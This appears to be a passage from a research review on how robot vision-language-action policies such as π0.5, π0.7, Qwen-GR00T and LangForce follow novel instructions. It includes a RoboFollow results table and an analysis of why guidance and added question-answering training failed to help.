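A general language model can interpret far more requests than a robot policy can. It could turn "I'd like something to eat soup with" into "pick up the spoon" and leave only the movement to the policy. But the policy may ignore the new command too, and do whatever is usual in that scene.

In Ai and colleagues' coaching experiment, a person guided robots through unfamiliar kitchen tasks one step at a time, with instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". A human coach should be at least as good an interpreter as a language model, yet the models before π0.7 performed very poorly. Ai and colleagues attribute this to weak command-following, though the older models may also have lacked some of the movements. π0.7 could follow the coach. They then used the coach's instructions to train a higher-level policy to give such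 commands itself, and on five tasks it did about as well as the live coaching.

The type of command passed to the motor policy matters too. Glossop and colleagues argue that a policy trained on "turn left" and "turn right" is less prone to the shortcut, because these words predict the movement whatever the picture shows. But the interpreter then has to do more to connect the instruction to the scene. When a vision-language model chose among these commands as the robot drove, the system did poorly on every type of navigation task. They attribute this to the model's poor grasp of the scene's geometry and to errors in the movements themselves.

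CaP-X's results on LIBERO-PRO are consistent with this. Its success rate was similar whether the researchers moved the objects or changed the request, so neither the objects' usual positions nor the usual task seems to dominate its behaviour. It still failed at least 80 per cent of the time on average, and seeing and handling the objects remain likely obstacles.

### Why the same remedies failed on RoboFollow

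Guo and colleagues tested several of these ideas on the 16 RoboFollow tasks that involve colour, size, shape and action, which all start from the same scene. They fine-tuned each policy on 800 demonstrations. The table gives the intent scores.

| Policy | As in training | Objects swapped | New instructions | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 93.6% | 75.7% | 37.8% | 45.8% |
| π0.5 with guidance, ω = 1.2 | 55.9% | 50.4% | 31.2% | 31.2% |
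| π0.5 with guidance, ω = 1.5 | 43.6% | 37.8% | 28.6% | 24.6% |
| Qwen-GR00T | 67.9% | 6.3% | 31.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-GR00T with general questions | 60.1% | 3.5% | 26.4% | 18.9% |
| Qwen-GR00T with questions about the scene | 68.2% | 0.0% | 21.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-GR00T with both kinds of question | 66.6% | 2.9% | 30.8% | 0.0% |
| LangForce | 65.1% | 6.3% | 18.6% | 0.0% |

Qwen-GR00T combines a stronger backbone, Qwen3-VL, with GR00T's action module. Before robot training, Qwen3-VL answered 19 of 20 questions about the scene correctly, while π0.5's fine-tuned backbone answered three. Qwen-GR00T still did worse than π0.5 at every level. For three versions, robot training also included answering questions about pictures to preserve the backbone's knowledge, but this did not help overall.

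π0.5 also had extensive robot training before fine-tuning, so the comparison does not show that a better backbone is useless. Qwen-GR00T scored 67.9 per cent on the training tasks, so it had not fully learned even those. LangForce is built on the same design, which makes Qwen-GR00T the fair baseline for it. The two scored the same with swapped objects, which suggests that LangForce's poor results with moved objects on LIBERO-PRO come from the underlying model rather than from too much reliance on language.

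The failure of guidance has a different explanation. In Fang and colleagues' scenes, one task dominated the training data, so the policy's movement without an instruction was a stable estimate of the habit to correct. Guo and colleagues argue that with 16 equally common tasks, the policy can only guess when it has no instruction. Suppose the correct movement is 4 centimetres to the left and the ordinary policy already makes it, so a₁ = +4. If the guess is also +4, guidance with ω = 1.5 leaves the movement unchanged. If the guess is −4, the result is −4 + 1.5 × 8 = +8, twice as far as it should go. The correction therefore varies with the guess, which fits the erratic movements Guo and colleagues saw.

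These results are compatible with the gains of Fang and colleagues, who asked for a different task in scenes where one task dominated. Guidance helped there by making the familiar scene less influential. The policies in RoboFollow already needed the instruction to tell their training tasks apart, but they could not recombine its parts or apply it to a new layout. Guidance cannot fix this, because amplifying the instruction's effect does not correct a policy's misinterpretation of it.

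LangForce's results differ between the two studies for a similar reason. Lian and colleagues' vegetable test covered choices that the policy had practised, whereas most of RoboFollow tested unfamiliar combinations or layouts. The studies conflict only over whether better use of the instruction during training leads to general understanding. RoboFollow's evidence on that question is more direct, but it comes from a small training set.

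Guo and colleagues did not test APT, CAST's generated instructions or training as broad as π0.7's, and they explicitly leave open whether broader data would close the gap. π0.7's success with reversed tasks makes it plausible that it would. A direct test would be to fine-tune π0.7 on RoboFollow's 16 tasks and then give it commands for the combinations left out of training.
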